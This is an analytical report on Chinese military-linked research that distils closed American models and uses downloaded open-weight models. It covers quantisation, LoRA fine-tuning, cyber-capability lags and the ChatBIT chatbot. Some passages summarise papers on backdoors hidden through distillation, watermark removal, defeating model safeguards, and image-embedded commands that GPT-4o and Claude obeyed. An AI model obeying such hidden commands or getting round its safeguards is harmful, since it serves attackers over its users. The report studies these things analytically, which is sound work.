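The abstract by You and colleagues follows the Notre Dame abstract almost sentence by sentence. Both define a code summary, note that ChatGPT writes them well, object to sending code to an "untrusted" third party, and propose using an open-source model trained on GPT-3.5's output instead. Su and McMillan released their code and all of GPT-3.5's answers. The PLA researchers could have downloaded the answers and repeated the experiment without an OpenAI account, much as the developers of the 2023 ChatGPT copies used conversations that people had posted online. They could also have collected new answers. If they used the published answers, they trained on a restricted model's outputs in a way that no country ban or identity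 check could have stopped.

The resemblance also limits what outsiders can learn from the paper about the PLA's motives. The worry about untrusted third parties fits a military unit well, but American academics raised it first, about companies that don't want to lose custody of their code. Baptista says the Chinese researchers made a more specific claim, that third-party models are unsuitable for classified information. He presumably took this from the body of the paper, since the abstract doesn't mention classified information or military code.

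Baptista also writes that the unit used GPT-3.5 "to process sensitive military source code". Taken literally, this would mean that the researchers sent OpenAI the code they wanted to protect. More likely, the unit followed or planned to follow the Notre Dame design, in which GPT-3.5 receives only public code and the finished student handles the private code on its owner's machines. Baptista calls the student a domestic model, but the abstract says only that it was open-source, and if the unit used jam, the student was American, like GPT-3.5.

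The paper's published details give only the unit's number and city, and Baptista and Cheung describe the unit differently. Baptista calls it a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, without giving a source. Cheung thinks it may belong to the PLA Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because a Jamestown reference book assigns all unit numbers beginning with 96 to that force. Both could be right, since a missile force has its own intelligence and computer specialists. Cheung's reasoning can be checked, but it doesn't show what the unit does, and a paper about describing Java code isn't evidence of a missile application.

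### Training data from Claude at the North University of China

Researchers at the North University of China, which grew out of the ordnance industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate synthetic training data for a text classifier, according to Baptista. The classifier sorts text into fixed categories, and the researchers proposed using it for social media monitoring and content moderation. This is the only described case in which an Anthropic model was the teacher. Haiku was the smallest of the Claude 3 models, which Anthropic introduced in March 2024.

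Cheung's notes cite the wrong paper for this case, a study of attacks on military command systems. A paper whose title fits the classifier, "Low-resource text new strategy classification in hardware-limited environments", appears under his passage about watermarks. Yin Zhaoyu, Song Wen'ai and Liu Honghao published it in a Chinese electronics journal in 2025. "Low-resource" normally means that few labelled examples exist. A developer with few examples can ask a large model to write some for each category, then train a small classifier on them. The classifier learns to recognise the categories but not to write or reason as Claude does, so it gains only a narrow capability from the larger model.

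Cheung says the researchers used "multi-objective knowledge distillation". The term usually means that the student model is trained on several objectives at once, such as matching both the correct labels and a teacher model's probabilities. Claude's customers receive only text, so any teacher probabilities presumably came from another model. Neither Baptista nor Cheung reports how many examples Claude wrote or how accurate the classifier was, so readers cannot judge how much Claude contributed.

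If the researchers queried Haiku themselves, as Baptista's wording suggests, they probably got around Anthropic's ban on users in China. The case is therefore better evidence of access to a restricted model than Unit 96941's, because that unit may have used answers Su and McMillan had already published. But it is weaker evidence of military use, because the classifier has obvious civilian uses.

### Step-by-step reasoning at Xidian University

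In Cheung's third major case, unlike the other two, the student model learned from an American model's reasoning steps. In *Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models Based on Chain of Thought*, Li, Pu and colleagues (2024) aimed to make small models solve problems step by step. Four of the five authors were at Xidian University. The fifth, a master's student, was at a counterterrorism laboratory of the Engineering University of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary internal security force.

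The teacher was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a version of GPT-3.5 available through OpenAI's API. The students were six small models from Google's T5 and Flan-T5 families and OpenAI's GPT-2. All six have published weights, and the largest has about 355 million parameters. Li and colleagues used eight public sets of short problems. Four contained school arithmetic, and the other four involved working out a date, tracking three swapped objects, joining the last letters of four names, and determining whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or hadn't flipped it.

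The researchers first had the teacher solve every training problem and show its working. They then grouped similar problems and picked one typical, correctly answered problem from each group. The teacher solved all the problems again, this time given these worked examples, and the researchers trained the students on the results. In some runs the teacher wrote eight solutions to each problem. Li and colleagues also noticed that the working usually contained the answer, so they no longer needed a second request for it, which halved the cost.

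The worked examples raised the teacher model's accuracy on every set, for instance from 79 to 98 per cent on one arithmetic set. The student models' results varied far more.

| Problems | Teacher, with worked examples | Best student trained on its solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (four sets) | 79 to 98% | Below 20% on every set |
| Working out dates | 79% | 83% |
| Tracking three swapped objects | 63% | 75% |
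| Joining last letters | 82% | 70% |
| Coin flips | 100% | 100% |

Two of the best students beat their teacher, probably because Li and colleagues screened its solutions before training. Object-tracking and coin-flip problems follow the same procedure each time, which a very small model can learn. Arithmetic word problems require the model to work out which operations to use, and none of the students learned to do that reliably. On dates, the Flan-T5 students did worse with the new training data than with data from the older method. Li and colleagues also found that the teacher's eight solutions to one problem were too similar to add much. They concluded that small models can acquire excellent logical reasoning through distillation, but the students' arithmetic scores contradict this.

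Cheung overstates this case. He writes that the researchers "greatly improve[d]" model performance and corrected weaker outputs by hand. The paper uses that phrase for the accuracy, quality and quantity of the teacher model's data, and the researchers' "correction" was to choose only problems with correct answers as worked examples. Cheung also cites OpenAI policies from October 2025 and January 2026 to argue that the use was improper, but the researchers had finished their experiments by April 2024, so those policies can't establish whether the work broke OpenAI's terms at the time.

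Li and colleagues state no military or police purpose and present their method as a way to deploy language models more cheaply. They say they chose their teacher model because they were improving on a South Korean university's method and needed a comparable OpenAI model, and OpenAI had withdrawn the older ones. They suggest that future researchers try better teachers.

The experiment was small and cheap. The eight training sets contain 3,235 problems, so generating eight solutions to each would produce about 26,000. These would cost about $50 at the prices Li and colleagues give, assuming 1,000 tokens of prompt and 200 of solution. Anthropic counted millions of exchanges in the commercial campaigns it reported. A military laboratory with a purpose as narrow as this experiment's could stay far below that volume, and a provider that looks mainly for very large campaigns might never notice it.

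The fourth paper in which researchers trained on a closed American model's outputs comes from Guizhou Minzu University. Cheung mentions in a note that a team there also used GPT-3.5 as a teacher and kept only answers that agreed with one another. He reports no military link.

### Sorting the other papers

The remaining papers are easier to assess by the role of distillation in each than by who wrote them. The table leaves out the law article, two general works on distillation, a second paper on backdoors and a survey of cyber threat analysis.

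| Institution | Subject | Role of distillation | Closed American model as teacher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA Unit 96941 | Code summaries | Trains a student on GPT-3.5's summaries | Yes, possibly from published data |
| North University of China | Text classification | Trains a student on examples from Claude 3 Haiku | Yes |
| Xidian University and People's Armed Police | Step-by-step reasoning | Trains students on GPT-3.5's solutions | Yes |
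| Guizhou Minzu University | Consistent answers | Trains a student on GPT-3.5's answers | Yes, with no reported military link |
| National University of Defense Technology | Image processing on drones | Shrinks a model | None reported |
| Academy of Military Sciences | Target recognition at sea | Shrinks a model | None reported |
| China Electronics Technology Group | Street cameras | Shrinks a model | None reported |
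| University of Science and Technology of China | Backdoors in shared training | Makes tampering harder to notice | None reported |
| Air Force Engineering University and others | Attacks on closed models | Builds a stand-in for the target | None reported |
| Army Engineering University | Protection against copying | Is the threat the researchers want to stop | None reported |
| PLA Information Engineering University and others | Removing watermarks | Keeps a teacher's abilities without its watermark | None reported |
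| Army Engineering University | Defeating safeguards | Puts attack methods into small tools | None reported |
| Nanjing University of Science and Technology | Hidden instructions in pictures | None, judging by the title | Not applicable |

#### Smaller models for drones, ships and cameras

The papers closest to combat are among those about shrinking models. A 2024 paper describes an image-processing model for drones from the National University of Defense Technology, which would help with navigation and targeting decisions. In a study published in 2026, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware during simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

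Baptista mentions no American teacher model in either case, and there is little reason to suspect one. A laboratory that wants to fit its own recognition model onto a small processor can use that model as the teacher, with access to all its output probabilities. Chinese central and local governments also subsidise "model lightweighting" and edge computing (running models on devices such as drones and satellites instead of in data centres). Laboratories in these programmes would probably publish papers on distillation even if no American company sold access to a language model.

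The same applies to the work on street cameras by engineers at a smart-city institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group. They shrank large security models to fit the processors inside the cameras, so that the cameras could identify faces in crowds in poor light. Cheung says that most distillation for public security appears to use Chinese teacher models, but adds that many Chinese models have learned partly from Western ones. The American contribution would then be indirect, and it can't be measured from these papers.

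Cheung says another institute of the same company used these techniques to build tools for collecting intelligence, detecting malware and tracing cyberattacks. He cites a paper called "Survey on applications of large language models in cyber threat analysis". The title suggests a review of other people's work, which would be poor evidence that the institute built such tools.

#### Security research

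"A Knowledge Distillation-Based Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning", a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China, does not concern copying an American model, judging by its title. Cheung describes it as an effort to avoid detection in distillation attacks. In federated learning, several organisations train one model together without pooling their data. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that one participant plants in the shared model. Cheung's own note explains that distillation weakens the irregularities by which defenders recognise a tampered model, so the researchers were studying how to disguise sabotage of a jointly trained model.

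"Black-box attack method based on improved knowledge distillation" is a paper by researchers at the Air Force Engineering University, the PLA Information Engineering University and an undisclosed PLA unit. They distilled several teacher models into a stand-in for a closed system and then developed attacks on the stand-in. Cheung concludes that the purpose was to train tools for adversarial distillation. In this field, though, an attack usually means finding inputs that make a model give wrong answers, and researchers build a stand-in because they can examine it freely. The paper's title supports that reading. The word "adversarial" probably adds to the confusion, since machine-learning researchers use it for such attacks and American officials use it for unauthorised copying.

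A military project on data security funded this work. Cheung infers that the PLA is interested in distillation partly because it wants models good enough to keep control of its data and algorithms. Any armed force could plausibly want that, but the name of a grant is weak evidence of the PLA's motives.

PLA-affiliated researchers have also studied ways to defeat commercial models' safeguards and to hide a distilled model's origin. A group at Nanjing University of Science and Technology tested whether written commands hidden in pictures of tanks and warships could mislead GPT-4o and two versions of Claude, and reported that the models obeyed. Its paper also covers defences, which an armed force would need if it used such models in its own command systems. As far as the title and Cheung's summary show, the researchers didn't train anything on the models' answers.

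In a January 2026 paper, researchers at the Army Engineering University studied how to protect models from "data-free distillation", in which a copier without the original training data reconstructs a model's abilities from its responses. They proposed masking some of the information that a model's outputs reveal. PLA researchers apparently expect to have models worth copying, and they face the same problem as OpenAI and Anthropic of how to stop others from copying their models.

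### Intent, capability and deployment

The evidence of intent is good but limited. Researchers at a PLA unit and at two institutions with military or security links chose closed American models as teachers and named them in their papers. Cheung sees in the literature a "deliberate, premeditated effort" to distil frontier reasoning. Of the papers he describes, the Xidian study comes closest to this description, but its researchers picked GPT-3.5 because an earlier method had used an OpenAI model. The code summaries and the text classifier didn't require the teacher's reasoning. A coordinated programme may exist, but individual researchers using the best-known models they could reach could also have produced a few unrelated papers on small tasks.

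Civilian researchers in China were doing much the same. *Research on automatic extraction of technical and function words extraction method*, a study of patents on connected vehicles, fine-tuned the Chinese model ChatGLM3 on ChatGPT's outputs. The terms that the fine-tuned versions extracted were more often correct than ChatGPT's, but they missed more terms than ChatGPT did. This was an ordinary way to build a specialised tool, so a military author who did the same may have given little thought to acquiring restricted technology.

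Cheung cites Han Shuo, a legal scholar at Xiangtan University, who examined the terms of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and found their clauses against distillation practically unenforceable. Han argues that copyright protects how something is expressed, while distillation takes what a model can do. He proposes a Chinese law that would let developers distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the owners object. Han seems to take the legal objections seriously, since he proposes a licence and his title refers to "legal risks and compliance countermeasures", but Cheung presents his work as a case for disregarding them.

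The papers are much stronger evidence of intent than of capability. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were not their developers' best models when the papers appeared. The student models whose size is known have fewer than 400 million weights, and they summarise short pieces of code and solve puzzles. The results are consistent with the finding that narrow abilities are easy to copy, but they contain no sign that a military institute has reproduced a frontier model's ability in software engineering, cyber operations or planning. Cheung's point about publication delays suggests that newer work may have gone further.

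None of the four papers with American teacher models describes a model in service. Cheung's summary does not separate the distilled models that police, military and cyber organisations already use from those that researchers have only proposed, so it is unclear how many are in use. The North University researchers only proposed an application. According to Baptista, Unit 96941's model was meant to run inside military networks, but neither he nor Cheung reports that any PLA programmer relies on it. The maritime experiment came closest to an operational setting, but it was a simulation, and no American teacher model was reported. The White House, the Pentagon, the PLA, China's foreign ministry and OpenAI did not respond to Reuters' questions, so none has confirmed or disputed the accounts.

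By 2025, a military laboratory had less need to distil GPT-3.5 because it could download the weights of far stronger models, including those DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Chinese military researchers had already built ChatBIT on Meta's downloadable LLaMA, as *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes. Distilling a closed American model remained useful mainly where that model could do something the downloadable ones couldn't, and none of the military tasks in these papers clearly required such a capability.

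## What a released model gives to whoever downloads it

An open-weight model is released as a set of files. The largest contain the weights, and smaller ones describe the architecture, list the tokens the model uses and set out the licence. Free software can load these files and run the model. Developers normally don't release the training data, so someone who downloads a model can use and alter it but can't reproduce its training.

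Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without further contact with the developer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, did this with GLM-5.2, a model that Zhipu published in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, ran them on its own cloud servers and never sent a question to Zhipu's API. Zhipu could not see the tests, some of which asked for help with cyberattacks.

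Whoever downloads a released model can run it on a network with no internet connection, fine-tune it on secret data, compress it for a smaller machine and copy it onto as many computers as they own. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that holders can remove a model's safeguards and that nobody can undo a release.

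### Which models developers publish

People can rarely download a restricted model itself, because publishing its weights would end the restriction. Companies that sell access to their best models tend to publish smaller ones, or older ones they have replaced. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5 as a closed model. Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b at 140.8 on its Capabilities Index, about the same as GPT-5 nano (141.0), the smallest and weakest GPT-5 model, and below GPT-5 itself (150.0). Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models and keeps Gemini closed.

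Moonshot has published its most capable model, Kimi K3. Anyone who downloads K3 gets the same model that Moonshot sells to its customers. K3 competes with the restricted American models but is a different model. A downloaded model may also have been distilled from a closed one, as several versions of Qwen were if Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba is right.

### How much memory a model needs

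A computer needs enough fast memory to hold the model's weights. The number of bytes needed is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Developers often use 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, so a model with 13 billion weights needs 26 GB. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives a figure of 350 GB for the 175 billion weights of OpenAI's GPT-3, which is also two bytes per weight.

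Quantisation reduces this by storing each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small groups and stores one scale for each group. If a group contains the weights 0.70, −0.33 and 0.12, and the scale is 0.1, the software stores 7, −3 and 1. When the model runs, the software multiplies these numbers by the scale to get 0.70, −0.30 and 0.10. The errors are small, but they occur throughout the network. At 4 bits, the 13-billion-weight model needs 6.5 GB, plus a little for the scales.

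The table applies the same arithmetic to larger models. An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, with its own fast memory.

| Weights | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Hardware that could hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 26 GB | 13 GB | 6.5 GB | A desktop computer with a good graphics card |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB | A desktop computer with a 24 GB graphics card |
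| 175 billion | 350 GB | 175 GB | 88 GB | Two 80 GB accelerators |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | A server with eight 80 GB accelerators |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | A server with eight 288 GB accelerators |

The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and the amount grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users. A server with barely enough memory for the weights may therefore serve very few users.

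Compression reduces accuracy, but often not by much. CAISI ran an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 and checked it by reproducing Zhipu's published scores on two tests. Compressing to four bits is riskier if the developer trained the model at higher precision. Moonshot avoided this by training K3 to work with 4-bit weights from fine-tuning onwards, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the documentation that accompanies the weights. Other companies also compress published models and redistribute them. The American chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) put its own 4-bit version of K3 on Hugging Face on 14 August, less than three weeks after Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights.

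K3 needs far less computation than its size suggests. Moonshot divided most of the network into 896 parts, called experts, and the model selects 16 of them for each token. It therefore uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights per token, or under 4 per cent. But the next token may need different experts, so the whole model has to stay in memory.

Models small enough to run on a vehicle or a drone are also further behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year. An armed force that needs a model on a small device may therefore wait longer for a given ability than one that can run the largest open-weight models.

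### Fine-tuning on secret data

Once the weights are on its own machines, a military user can train the model on classified reports without showing the reports to outsiders. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes much more memory than running the model because the training software stores extra numbers for each weight it adjusts. Hu and colleagues at Microsoft reported that fine-tuning GPT-3 this way took 1.2 TB of memory. Their method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), reduced that to 350 GB, about what it takes to hold the model's weights alone.

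Much of a language model consists of large tables of weights, called matrices. Each matrix W turns a list of input numbers x into a list of output numbers Wx. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices, A and B:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix and the rank (the width of the narrow matrices) is 16, A reduces the 5,120 input numbers to 16 and B expands them back to 5,120. Training adjusts only A and B.

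Entries in W: 5,120 × 5,120 = 26,214,400

Entries in A and B: (16 × 5,120) + (5,120 × 16) = 163,840

Share trained: 163,840 / 26,214,400 ≈ 0.6%

B starts as all zeros, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins. After training, the user can add BA to W permanently, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original.

The method assumes that a model can be adapted to a task with a fairly simple change that a few combinations of inputs can express. Hu and colleagues found good support for this on ordinary language tasks. On a model with 355 million weights, they trained only 0.8 million and averaged 89.0 over eight tests, against 88.9 for full fine-tuning. For GPT-3, one or two combinations (a rank of one or two) were enough, although the matrices had 12,288 rows.

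The trained matrices, A and B, make up a small file that the user can store separately from the model. "LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" describes a GPT-3 add-on of 35 MB. One copy of the model with a hundred such add-ons would take about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for a hundred complete copies. An armed force could keep one downloaded model on a server and load one add-on for translating intercepted messages and another for extracting unit names from reports. The downloaded weights are public, but an add-on trained on classified text might reproduce parts of it and would presumably need the same protection as the text.

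LoRA is less suitable for teaching a model a large body of new knowledge. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks require more trainable weights, which fits what Gudibande and colleagues concluded about fine-tuning in general. A user who needs a new ability, rather than a new format or vocabulary, probably has to download a stronger model.

### What the holder has to do without

A downloaded model doesn't improve by itself. When the developer releases a better version, the holder has to download it, test it and repeat the fine-tuning, because a fine-tuned add-on works only with the weights it was trained on. The developer may also delay or withhold the next version. In August 2026 Zhipu postponed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work, as Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The delay was short,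 since by mid-October Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cyber operations.

The holder also doesn't get the services that a provider builds around its model, such as web search and a secure place to run programs. A user on an isolated network has to build substitutes. The agent software may be easier to replace. Moonshot AI recommends its own program, Kimi Code, for K3, but the company's published scores suggest that the choice matters little. On one programming test, K3 scored 67.5 with Kimi Code and 67.3 with a simpler public program, and on Moonshot's own test it did slightly better with Anthropic's Claude Code.

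The holder must also supply the computing capacity. A provider can spread a surge in requests across many servers, but a military user has only the machines it has bought and can power. Some open models appear cheap to run. In AISI's price comparison, a simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, which may be below cost. A military server that stands idle most of the day would cost much more per token.

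### How far open models are behind

Researchers usually express the gap as the number of months between an open model's release and that of the earliest closed model to score at least as high. This can make an open model look closer to the frontier than it is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) matched GLM-5.2's score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined measure, with that of GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months before GLM-5.2. But by June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 60.

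Epoch AI's index measures general ability. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points. By May 2026 the average since January had risen to four months, or 8 points. SCSP later gave scores of 163 for Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3. Epoch AI also gave 158 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, so on this measure K3 was about three months behind when it appeared in July. The scores are uncertain by several points, with an interval of 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5, so the 5-point gap between Fable 5 and K3 is imprecise.

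CAISI estimates a longer lag. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber operations, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model appeared only about two months behind. V4 Pro answered 97 per cent of the problems correctly on one public mathematics test, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 92 per cent. But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60.

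Developers can train for well-known tests, sometimes by accident, and they choose which results to publish. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, so its estimate is a better guide to how V4 Pro would do on work its developers are unfamiliar with, which includes most of a military user's tasks. CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to lead, so it has an interest in the result, but it also used public tests and published the scores.

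AISI tested only cyber skills. It first gave the models 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months earlier. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

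AISI summarises these results as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. This range understates V4-Pro's lag on the simulated network, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading cyber model even when Anthropic released it. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such exercises. It also warns that open models may not match the large improvements that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026.

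The first tests of K3 suggest that this warning was justified. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, the models had to write programs to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. AISI and CAISI did not say how many months behind K3 was. In October Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the leading open model on its cyber index, was six to seven months behind.

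| Published | Source | Open model | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best available, on average | General ability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, some unpublished tests | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best available, on average | General ability | 4 months |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 3.4 months |
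| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several fields, some unpublished tests | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber operations | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models | Judging furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber operations | 6 to 7 months |

Open models trail the frontier by three to four months on the combined indexes, and by four to eight months on most tests that cover particular skills or use unpublished questions. The longer figures are probably more accurate for demanding military work. However, none of the tests used a military task, and the best open model in one field may be mediocre in another.

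The cyber comparisons also measure closed models at their strongest. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with the providers' filters switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. Someone who wants help with an attack may get more from an open model six months behind than from a better closed one that refuses. The filters also affect some of Moonshot's results. K3 beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35 on a test of long programming projects, but Moonshot acknowledges that Fable 5 hit "fallbacks" on 35 per cent of the tasks, which may have lowered its score.

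### When a few months matter

The same lag can be trivial on an easy task and decisive on a hard one. CAISI's method shows why. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A more capable model has higher odds of success by the same factor on every task. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points roughly triples those odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's.

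| V4 Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 5% | 43% |

The better model can add little on a task that V4 Pro almost always completes. Translating manuals and sorting messages are probably such tasks, so an armed force that uses an open model for them loses almost nothing. On a task that V4 Pro nearly always fails, the closed model may be the only one worth using. The calculation treats ability as a single number, so it can't predict how a model will do in a particular field, but K3's results show the same pattern. By Moonshot's figures, K3 slightly outscores Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions, but it never gained full control in the tests with the Chrome flaws.

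A lag also matters more when an opponent is working on the same problem. Suppose a closed model can find a type of software flaw half a year before any open model can. Defenders with access to the closed model can use that time to find and repair the flaws. AISI regards the lag as a short period in which to prepare. An attacker with an open model may then be able to find the most valuable flaws only after they have been repaired. A translation model from last year, by contrast, is still useful because translating a manual doesn't depend on doing it before an opponent does.

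The lag doesn't protect defenders who are slow to install fixes. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had already published the fixes, but users had not yet received them. The model didn't have to find the flaws, because the fixes revealed them. An attacker whose capabilities are six months behind the frontier can succeed if the update takes long enough to arrive.

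Repeated attempts can make up for some of the difference too. K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten tries, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. If K3's true success rate is one in ten and the tries are independent, it has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. One success is weak evidence for that rate, and the simulation had no defenders. On a real network, the first failures might alert the defenders, so repetition is more useful for work that an attacker can practise in private, such as testing an exploit on its own copy of a program.

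For many other military uses, the time it takes to put a model into service matters more than its age. An armed force has to fine-tune a downloaded model, test it, connect it to existing systems and train people to use it. If that takes two years, a lag of four or eight months at the start makes little difference to what its soldiers end up with.

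## Military projects built on American open-weight models

The best-documented military project to use a downloaded American model is ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions that six Chinese researchers described in a June 2024 paper. They made it by fine-tuning weights of Meta's LLaMA that were more than a year old, and intended it for open-source intelligence, which analysts gather from public material. The project drew wide attention that November, when Pomfret and Pang reported on it for Reuters in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* and Sunny Cheung wrote about it for the Jamestown Foundation.

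### ChatBIT

Two of the ChatBIT paper's six authors worked at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's leading research body. Geng Guotong was at its Military Science Information Research Center and Li Weiwei at its National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. The lead author, Zhang Huaping, and two others were at the Beijing Institute of Technology, whose initials presumably gave the model its name. The sixth was at Minzu University. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology publishes the journal that carried the paper, but the journal's record lists only one grant, from Beijing's municipal science foundation. ChatBIT looks more like an academic project with military participants than one that a PLA unit ordered.

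Zhang and colleagues thought general language models invented facts too often for intelligence work. They fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 dialogue records they had collected online, so they didn't need any secret data. In *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, Cheung (2024) lists classified documents among the material Chinese researchers have used to adapt Llama, but he cites an article on policing for this.

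Sources differ on which version of Llama the researchers used. Cheung says the 13-billion-parameter model was based on Llama 2, but the paper's abstract names LLaMA-13B. Cheung also describes the base model as introduced in early 2023 and trained on a trillion tokens, which fits the original LLaMA. Llama 2 came out in July 2023. The base was almost certainly the first version. Meta had released Llama 3.2 by the time Reuters reported on ChatBIT.

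Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, an academic chatbot with the same LLaMA base. They used BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases a model's answer shares with a reference answer. ChatBIT led by 2.4 points on BLEU and by 1.6 to 3.2 points on three versions of ROUGE, on scales that normally run to 100. The researchers concluded that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information, but these scores can't establish that. If the reference answer is "the laboratory develops military drones" and a model writes "the laboratory develops military tanks", four of the five words match, so the answer scores 80 per cent on the version of ROUGE that counts single words, even though it gets the one important fact wrong.

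Cheung also describes two sample questions from the paper. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. ChatBIT also gave a fuller explanation of a concept used in evaluating weapons. Developers tend to pick examples that favor their own model, and Vicuna was a weak model to compare against. Cheung notes that Llama was trained on little Chinese text. If the questions were in Chinese, part of ChatBIT's lead may have come from additional training in the language.

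The researchers hoped to explore using ChatBIT for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. They did not say whether it had entered service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. A month later, The Diplomat nevertheless wrote that the PLA had begun deploying a version of Llama.

### Where the 90 per cent figure came from

Pomfret and Pang reported that ChatBIT outperformed some other models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4, and that the ChatBIT researchers did not explain how they defined performance. A later headline in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* instead put ChatBIT's own performance at around 90 per cent of GPT-4's.

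The figure probably comes from *Vicuna* (2023), in which LMSYS, a team from Berkeley and several other universities, announced the chatbot of that name. LMSYS gave five chatbots 80 questions and had GPT-4, which did not compete, mark the answers out of ten. In the direct comparison with ChatGPT, Vicuna scored a total of 638 to ChatGPT's 693, or 92 per cent of ChatGPT's score. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging programming and mathematics.

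The claim therefore seems to have changed twice. Vicuna's score as a percentage of ChatGPT's became a percentage of GPT-4's ability, and some readers then attributed that percentage to ChatBIT. Even the original figure was generous. LMSYS had trained Vicuna on about 70,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT, and Gudibande and colleagues later found that copies of this kind picked up ChatGPT's style much better than its skill. ChatBIT's measured result was a small lead in wording over one of these copies.

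### How much ChatBIT mattered

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A company spokesperson called the alleged role of one outdated model irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that ChatBIT could have gained much from 100,000 records, which she called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models.

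Pineau was comparing fine-tuning data with pre-training data, but ChatBIT already had what LLaMA had learned from its trillion pre-training tokens. A hundred thousand records is a respectable size for a fine-tuning set, larger than the one LMSYS used for Vicuna. Her doubt about the result is still reasonable, because LLaMA-13B was a limited base model by the standards of late 2024 and was weak in Chinese.

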